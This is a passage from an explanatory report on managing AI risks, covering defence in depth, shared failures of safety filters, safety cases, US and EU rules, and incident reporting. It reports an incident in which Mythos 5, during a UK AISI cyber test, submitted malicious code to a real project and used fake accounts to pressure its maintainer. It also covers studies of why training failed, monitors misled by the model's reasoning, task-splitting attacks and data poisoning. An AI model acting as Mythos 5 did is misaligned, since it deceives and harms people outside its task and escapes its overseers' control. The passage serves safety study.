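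These limits also have weaknesses. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know which customers will use it for hiring, so those customers would have to do part of the testing. Raman and colleagues recommend adding qualitative assessments to the numbers and setting thresholds with the groups affected. Separate limits also don't show which problem to fix first when a company can't afford to fix them all.

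Multi-criteria decision methods can help with that choice. They compare options on several measures at once, and some do so without calculating a total. The figures in this example are invented.

| Way of releasing a model | Yearly chance of a deadly hospital attack | Serious outages per year | People out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | 2% | 4 | 10,000 |
| To vetted customers only | 0.5% | 3 | 9,000 |
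| To everyone, but without agents | 1.5% | 1 | 6,000 |

The first option is worse than the other two on every measure, so the developer can reject it without deciding how many jobs equal a life. Choosing between the other two is harder because vetting customers prevents more attacks, while removing agents prevents more outages and job losses.

The regulator might settle the matter by setting a fixed limit. If it allowed no more than a 1% chance of a deadly attack, for example, only vetting would qualify. Without such a limit, the developer could use an "outranking" method, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy pioneered in the 1960s. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on enough of the measures and not unacceptably worse on any. Removing agents is better on two of the three measures, but its chance of a deadly attack is three times as high, which might count as unacceptably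 worse. In that case neither option outranks the other, and someone has to choose between them and justify the choice.

Many multi-criteria methods avoid this outcome by weighting each measure and adding up the scores. The weights are exchange rates between the measures, so they bring back the dispute over who should set those rates.

### Checking the estimates

Evidence could settle some of the disagreements about probability, though not how many lost jobs equal a death. For example, Murray and colleagues' two groups gave estimates of about 58% and 33% for the same step. If researchers gave a suitable AI model to 100 people with the skills of typical criminals and had them attack a copy of a company's network, the number of successes would show which group was closer.

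Records of real incidents could test other parts of the estimates if the forecasters had recorded their forecasts beforehand. If the forecasts are accurate, about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance should happen. According to Jackson and colleagues, current records are too poor for much of this work. Sources differ widely on how much damage cyberattacks cause, and databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part.

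Even perfect records would help little with the rarest events. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years is 90% if Righetti's higher estimate of 1% a year is right, and 98.5% if the lower estimate of 0.15% is right, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone choose between the estimates.

Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and comparing the results. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks, but both might predict that vetting customers would prevent more of it than blocking certain requests. A developer could then choose between the two safeguards without knowing the total damage.

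## Whether the same safeguards serve every kind of risk

A developer that compares vetting customers with blocking requests also has to know how each safeguard affects other risks. One safety programme could cover misuse, accidents and societal harm if the same measures reduce all three. But if a measure against one risk makes another worse, someone has to weigh the two risks together.

### Layers of defence

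AI developers, like nuclear regulators, rely on defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe four layers in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. The first is training, when developers can remove dangerous material from the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The second is the product built on the model, where filters check what users type and what the model produces. The third comes after release, when the company watches for abuse and hidden watermarks help investigators trace AI-generated images and text. The fourth lies outside the company and includes controls on the laboratory materials needed for a biological attack.

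Suppose a criminal wants a model's help to hold a hospital's records to ransom. The model may refuse. If the criminal rewords the request and the model complies, a filter may detect the malware in its answer. If the filter misses it, the AI company may notice a suspicious pattern and close the account. If the attack goes ahead, a hospital with offline backups can restore its records.

Many of these layers also protect the hospital from a maintenance agent that oversteps its task. Training can teach the agent to stop when it lacks a password, monitoring can raise an alarm, and backups can restore the records whoever damaged them. The developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which systems it can reach. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing both accidental harm and misuse. One programme can therefore cover much of the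 work on both risks.

However, no single layer is reliable. According to the 2025 update, sophisticated attackers who had ten tries could get past a model's safeguards about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, safeguards that blocked about 93% of single attempts would still fail this often.

### When the layers fail together

Suppose a developer has three filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get through all three.

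Now suppose that one attack in twenty uses a trick that defeats all three filters. Of 10,000 attacks, 500 would get through this way. Each filter would still miss 10% of all attacks if it missed about 5.3% of the other 9,500, and only one or two of those would get past all three. The total is about 501, fifty times as many as before. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a common-cause failure, as when one flood disables both of a reactor's backup generators.

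Tests of each filter alone would show a miss rate of 10% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to run the same attacks through all three filters and count how many get past every one. Out of 1,000 attacks, the developer should expect about one to get through in the first case and 50 in the second.

How differently the layers work matters more than how many there are. A fourth filter with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 500 attacks that use the trick would get past it too. A different kind of check that caught half of those attacks would halve the total.

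Attackers also look for weaknesses. Someone who tries ten different attacks has about a 1% chance of getting through if the filters fail independently, and about a 40% chance if the filters share a weakness. Once somebody finds an attack that works, others can copy it, so the share of attacks that get through will rise above one in twenty.

Existing AI safeguards share weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who break a harmful task into steps and ask about each in a separate conversation. The model's refusal training and the filters may all fail because each step looks harmless. An attacker can also poison the training data. The 2025 update reports that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. If a developer used the poisoned model both as an agent and as that agent's monitor, the two could fail together, much as companies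 that share a model can suffer losses together.

A mistake in setting up a test can have the same effect. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The testers had told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. This one error both removed the barrier around the models and made what they had been told about their situation false.

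### Societal harm and resilience

Defence in depth is less useful against societal harm. Bengio and colleagues write that its measures mainly address accidents and malicious use and "may play less of a role in managing systemic risks", by which they mean roughly societal harm. Each layer gives someone a chance to stop a harmful event. When an employer replaces junior staff with a model that works as intended, there is no attack to block or fault to repair. Darius and colleagues give the example of growing political division on social media, which they trace to the interaction of the media, ranking algorithms and people's opinions.

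The same survey by Bengio and colleagues also describes some practices as suitable for all three kinds of risk, including continuous monitoring, staged release and defence in depth itself. The two statements are compatible if these practices help a little with societal harm. For instance, releasing a model in stages gives schools and employers more time to adapt, although it doesn't determine what they do with that time.

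For the harm that the other layers can't prevent, Bengio and colleagues turn to societal resilience, the ability of social systems to resist, recover from or adapt to harm. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. Resilience to job losses might mean unemployment benefits, retraining, or subsidies for employers that keep trainee posts. Schools could respond to weakened judgement by making pupils practise some skills without AI.

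Resilience is useful against more kinds of risk than any other layer. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week will cope better whether a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a power cut disables its computers. But an AI developer controls very little of that resilience, and taxpayers or the hospital usually pay for it. Resilience is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

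Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons, and discrimination. The specialists judged whether 27 measures would work against four risks that are systemic in the EU AI Act's sense: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table gives the lowest and highest level of agreement across the four risks for six of the measures.

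| Measure | Experts who agreed it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% to 86% |
| Independent audit before release | 62% to 87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% to 75% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51% to 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |

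The first three measures stood out because more than 60% of the experts agreed that they would work for every risk, and more than 40% chose them for their preferred combination. All three are ways to find problems and tell others about them. An audit might find that a model discriminates against job applicants or that it can write malware, but the developer would then need a different remedy for each. Filtering, the only measure in the table that acts on individual requests and answers, has the widest gap between its best and worst results. The survey therefore supports a common process more strongly than a common set of safeguards.

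The survey has other limits. The specialists gave opinions on how effective each measure would be if the law required it, companies carried it out well and competent regulators supervised it. Only about 8% of them worked in industry, and the four risks did not include job losses. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found little evidence on how well safeguards work across the varied ways people use AI.

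### Safeguards that conflict

AI safeguards can conflict, as the two purposes of the cockpit door did, often because attackers and defenders need the same help.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests a day about software flaws, 990 from engineers who want to repair them and 10 from criminals. A strict filter stops 90% of the criminals' requests (9) but also mistakenly stops 20% of the engineers' (198). A looser filter stops 60% of the criminals' requests (6) and 2% of the engineers' (about 20). With the looser filter, the model answers three more requests from criminals each day and about 178 more from engineers. Which filter makes hospitals safer depends on how much damage the criminals could do with those three answers and how many flaws the engineers would repair with theirs.

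Vetting users can ease this conflict, because a company can give trusted users a model that refuses fewer requests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the safety filters built into Fable 5, the closely related model on general release.

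Restricting access to a model also concentrates power. The company decides which hospitals, banks and governments can use it to find their flaws first, and a small hospital may never be invited. A more useful model gives its developer and chosen customers a larger advantage over everyone else. Concentration of power is one of the risks the EU Code asks companies to consider, so restricting access could reduce one risk under the Code while increasing another.

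Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can run, study and adapt the model, and no company can cut them off. But users can also remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't monitor them or close their accounts. Most of the protection in the middle two layers disappears at once. According to the 2025 update, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

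The update also found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, restricting a model mostly delays criminals from getting similar tools, and defenders could use that time to repair flaws. A company can also restrict a model now and publish it later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Developers can make openly published models less dangerous by selecting their training data. Bengio and colleagues report that a model that never learned dangerous material is harder to retrain for harmful use, and that the method seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer might leave out advanced virology, which would make the model less useful to medical researchers, but could hardly leave out programming, because the skills needed to repair software are also useful for attacking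 it.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy. To notice that someone has split a harmful task across several conversations, a company has to keep and link those conversations. A thief could steal these records or a government could demand them, and they may contain questions about an illness or complaints about an employer. Deleting them sooner protects privacy but makes a patient attacker harder to catch. Strict enforcement can also shut out safety researchers, whose tests may look like abuse. Monitoring what AI agents do, such as which files they open, usually intrudes less than reading what people write, but it does little to catch someone who only wants advice.

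### The July 2026 incident

Filters meant to stop criminals can also restrain the model itself. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says Astra's cyber filters are designed to block unsanctioned activity. Removing such filters for trusted users therefore also removes a protection against accidents.

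This had already happened to AISI in July 2026, when it gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on and the cyber filters off to measure what the models could do. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 turned from the exercise to a real software project unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious, the project did not accept it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

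Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

The incident has features of several categories of risk, and each category points to different safeguards. It was an accident by the usual definition, because no person intended the attack, but to the maintainer it would have looked like deliberate fraud. If many agents behaved this way, the volunteers who maintain public software might no longer be able to trust contributions from strangers, which would be a societal harm.

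| If the incident counts as | Safeguards it would call for |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Vet users, filter malicious code, suspend suspicious accounts |
| Accident | Limit internet access, state what is out of bounds, check that the task is solvable, monitor the agent live |
| Societal harm | Help volunteers review code, verify contributors, warn projects about deceptive agents |

Vetting would not have prevented the attack, because AISI was a trusted tester. The filters might have prevented it, but AISI needed them off for its measurements. The safeguards against accidents fit the causes best. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and that nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But some agents overstepped even when they had the right instructions.

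Judged against the four layers of defence in depth, the attack came close to succeeding. Training did not stop the model, and the filters were off. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then shut down the runs within an hour. Before the alarm, a careful reviewer outside AISI protected the project. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

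Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined why training had failed. They replayed the incident in a simulation, in which the model continued its task from a summary of earlier work. They edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack was easy to add and useful, but Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials.

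The model often justified the attack with poor reasoning. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, so an argument that wrongly presents an attack as harmless may mislead both the model and its monitor, which could produce a common-cause failure. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic found that, for this reason, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour.

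Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations, but it is unclear whether their training is a stronger layer of defence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the decline. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they more often recognised that they were being tested. If so, the results would be weak evidence of how those models behave when they don't suspect a test.

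AISI is adding live monitoring and now requires a reason for giving a model internet access. AISI (2026) said in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. These limits don't depend on the model's reasoning, and they would also restrain an agent hijacked by a criminal. But real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may appear less useful to criminals than it is. A safeguard against accidents can therefore make the risk of misuse harder to measure.

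## Whether methods from reactors and aircraft transfer to AI

Engineers design a reactor's containment to hold even if the core melts, and a good test environment for AI agents should likewise hold even if the model misbehaves. Other engineering methods depend on facts about reactors and aircraft that may not be true of AI. Critics point to six differences, some of which rule a method out, while others only make it slower, more expensive or less precise.

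### Use, design and speed of change

An aircraft maker certifies a design for a stated range of weights, speeds and altitudes. A general-purpose model has no such range, so its failure rate depends on what people ask it to do. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 office tasks and 1 of every 100 hospital tasks. If 1% of its work is in hospitals, it fails in about 2 of every 10,000 tasks overall. If that share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, even though the model is the same.

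This means a general-purpose model cannot have a single failure rate like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A regulator can still assess particular uses, as medicines regulators do when they approve a drug for a particular condition. A hospital could assess an agent for its own network and a fixed list of tasks. The developer would still have to deal with dangers that can arise in a conversation with any customer, such as help with weapons.

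Fault trees face a different problem, which is that nobody can currently draw a useful one of a model's insides. An engineer can calculate how often a backup generator will fail from the known failure rates of its parts. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers together, and Behrens and Özcan point out that even developers often don't fully understand the result. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect mathematical proofs of correctness to be hard to apply too, since engineers have long doubted how practical these are even for simpler software.

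But people do design the passwords, filters, network barriers and approval steps around the model. An analyst can draw a fault tree of these safeguards, treating the model as a single component and assuming it will misbehave. The tree might show that an agent could send money to a thief only if it escaped its sandbox and an employee also approved the payment. The tree would leave out any route the analyst had not thought of, and a capable model may find one.

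The speed of change in AI is mostly a problem of cost and timing. A reactor can run for decades on much the same design. If an AI regulator needed six months to review a model and the developer released a new one every four, each review would end after the next model was already in use. Nuclear regulators require operators to update their safety analysis when they alter a plant. An AI regulator could similarly examine a developer's safeguards once and then review only what is new in each model. A new ability could still invalidate the old evidence. For example, a network barrier that contained earlier models may not contain one that can find unknown software flaws.

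### Evidence, attackers and distance

A short failure record limits what a developer can prove with tests. If a system has a failure rate of p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new model.

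AI developers can run 3 million short trials on a computer for far less than 3 million flights would cost. But the trials are evidence about real use only if they resemble it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Nuclear analysts in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from, but they could estimate risks from the failure records of pumps and valves. Without comparable data for AI models, numerical limits on rare catastrophes are very hard to verify. Developers can still count ordinary failures, and they can test safeguards against a fixed set of severe scenarios without knowing how likely those scenarios are.

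Adaptive attackers also make probability estimates unreliable in the nuclear industry, so its regulators describe an attacker the plant must withstand. That method transfers to AI with some changes. Saboteurs have to reach a reactor in person and may get only one attempt, whereas someone attacking a model can try thousands of times from another country and then publish whatever works. An AI developer would therefore need a description that specifies the attacker's number of attempts, available time and software tools, and would have to revise it whenever a new technique spread.

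Some nuclear safety methods don't transfer to AI because they depend on knowing where an accident will begin. Authorities can plan an evacuation around a reactor, but an AI model can cause harm in a hospital that its developer has never heard of. Food and medicines are closer comparisons. Behrens and Özcan describe how food companies identify the points in production where they can remove a hazard, and how drug regulators monitor patients after a medicine goes on sale and change their assessment if the evidence changes. An AI company can do much the same while it runs the model on its own computers, but not after it publishes the model's weights, because it can't recall them.

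### Who draws which lesson

The works Hatz reviewed draw different lessons from nuclear history, and those on safety regulation within one country are the most optimistic. Akash Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below set limits, as nuclear operators do. Teams led by Judge and by Manheim stress the need for a single outside body with a clear mandate. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors check companies' governance and security while public bodies carried out the evaluations most important for safety. Trout looks to nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps what it must pay and requires it to carry insurance.

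Writers on international agreements are more doubtful. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most also stress that inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, and that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some would have inspectors track advanced computer chips instead. Ord argues that a leading AI developer can't count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work, because Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security.

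Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because it supplies concepts, shows what failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weak reason to copy a risk calculation, which works only if its assumptions hold. Writers who are optimistic about transfer mostly want to copy institutions. A rule that the developer must prove its case to an outsider transfers more easily than a fault tree, because it does not require a model to have parts with known failure rates.

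### Safety cases

The safety case combines that rule with an engineering method, so it is a good test of how much can transfer to AI. In a safety case, a developer or operator sets out step by step why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and gives evidence for each step. It can include probabilities but does not have to. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them.

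A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this maintenance agent will not cause a serious outage at this hospital". An argument then divides the claim into smaller ones, such as that the agent can't reach the systems that keep patients alive, and that staff can quickly undo anything it does elsewhere. The evidence for the first could be a record of the network settings that an outside engineer has checked. The evidence for the second could be the results of a timed drill in which staff restored the hospital's records from a backup. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram so that reviewers can see which evidence supports which claim.

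Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI framework that uses evidence alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, a reader can't tell why the evidence matters. If a model fails 50 test tasks, its developer still has to explain why those failures mean it could not help with a real attack, even when the attacker has better tools than the testers.

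In British nuclear regulation, the operator must write a safety case that describes the hazards and shows that it has reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the safety case but doesn't insist on one design, so two plants can satisfy it in different ways. This flexibility suits AI, where engineers have not yet agreed on the best safeguards, but it depends on a regulator with enough expertise to reject a bad safety case.

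*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases the same year.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises the more basic objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. To counter this confirmation bias, she wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

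The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 supports this objection. The aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on the dangers.

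Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company already wanted to do, a problem engineers call "paper safety". They think many AI safety cases are vulnerable to it because the developer writes them after finishing the model and argues mainly that its tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, they argue, is safe because of the engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed its test flights. They would start the case before training, with decisions such as which data to remove and whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read, and continue it until the company retires the model.

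Starting the safety case early would make it harder to invent a justification just before a release, but a team could still collect only favourable evidence at each stage. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history doesn't show that adding a risk case to a safety case would fail. Having an independent team look for flaws in the developer's argument would answer Leveson's objection more directly than starting earlier.

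In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It conceded that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

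Some of the safeguards in the November document suit a safety case well. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outsider could check both claims without understanding the model's inner workings, but a claim that the model has no hidden goals would be much harder to check.

### How safe is acceptable

The phrase "acceptably safe" also needs a definition. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of the harm can look infinite if an AI system has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but ALARP is usable only after someone has put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum probability for it. If the harm were infinite, no safeguard's cost could be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so developers could never stop adding safeguards.

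The levels in developers' frameworks have also been compared with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable protective equipment, such as an emergency shutdown system, must be. At level 2, for instance, a shutdown system that operates only in emergencies may fail between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the times it is needed. Industry standards define these levels, so two companies that claim the same level mean the same thing. AI developers define their own levels and mostly describe the safeguards each level requires, without saying how often those safeguards may fail.

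### One safety case for several kinds of risk

Feakins and colleagues give an example of a single case that covers two kinds of risk. Its main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. One branch deals with a possible accident, deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims. The other deals with misuse of the system to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both branches use the same structure, with separate arguments about controls during development, at release and afterwards.

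Putting both in one document can reveal connections that separate teams would miss. If the two branches relied on the same filter, a reviewer could ask what would happen if it failed. The document can also record trade-offs. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful material but can make it flatter users. A named "risk owner" then has to accept that side effect or pay for a remedy.

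Engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases apart, as Feakins and colleagues note. Evidence about accidents can remain valid until someone changes the system or its use, whereas a newly published attack can suddenly invalidate security evidence. Security evidence also has to stay secret. A single overall argument could work if it had a confidential security section that was reviewed more often than the rest.

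Methods from reactors and aircraft transfer much less well to societal harm. A developer can't produce evidence that its model will not reduce junior hiring across an economy, because employers and rival developers largely determine the outcome. A narrower claim about one use is possible. For example, a school could claim that pupils who use an AI tutor can still solve problems without it, and test this every term.

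### Who sets the limit and who checks

Other industries' institutions for managing risk may transfer to AI even where their risk calculations don't. In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan compared with AI, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies of the same type in the same country follow the same rules. The methods vary by industry. For example, regulators set maximum levels for pesticide residues in food, but weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits to patients. In AI, Behrens and Özcan found mainly voluntary promises. These loosely defined both the response and the conditions for it, and meeting the conditions would not necessarily lead to the response.

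That description is now partly out of date. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced deadlines for six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 for controls that monitor models' alignment and prevent unexpected access to computer systems. These controls mainly address accidents.

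Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, and the standards for the controls are internal. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether those rules are strict enough. OpenAI has backed two California bills that could help, one on a system for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

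Aviation also shows that a legal limit is not enough if the regulator relies too heavily on the company. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the original FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

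| Measure | Who would decide whether a risk is acceptable | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company, with an auditor it hires | Accidents, especially unexpected access to computer systems |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Mostly the company; the regulator could block a model but would set no binding safety standards | Catastrophic risks |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The regulator, which would have to approve an advanced model before release | Dangers from advanced models |
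| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | Dangers from advanced models; developers also liable for unintended actions that harm others |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The company, through its published framework | Catastrophes caused by a single incident |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | The company, subject to enforcement by the Commission | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, plus other systemic risks the company finds |

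The MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing because a developer would need permission before releasing a model. Licensing suits dangers that exist in one model and that an evaluator can test for, but it is a poor fit for job losses, which don't depend on any one model. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's require companies to look for broader harm to society, and they leave most of the judgement to the company.

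### Reporting incidents

Aviation authorities learn from near misses as well as crashes. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, so they have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

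AI developers must report some incidents, but there is no equally established channel for near misses. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. An agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox may trigger neither duty, although other developers could learn from it. The public knows about Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code because the organisations involved chose to publish accounts of it.

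In the review by Hatz, Ortega proposes that developers decide in advance which events they will report. One rule could cover every attempt by an agent to get around a permission, successful or not. Companies would also have to report how many tasks their agents carried out. Without that number, a rise from 100 attempts to 200 could mean either that agents had become more dangerous or that customers had used them twice as much.

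Reports of misuse need more secrecy, and rivals may be reluctant to share them. Ding, another author in the review, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI companies could send the details of an attack to a regulator, which would warn other developers without publishing the method. Tracking job losses would need a different source of information, such as regular government surveys of hiring by occupation.
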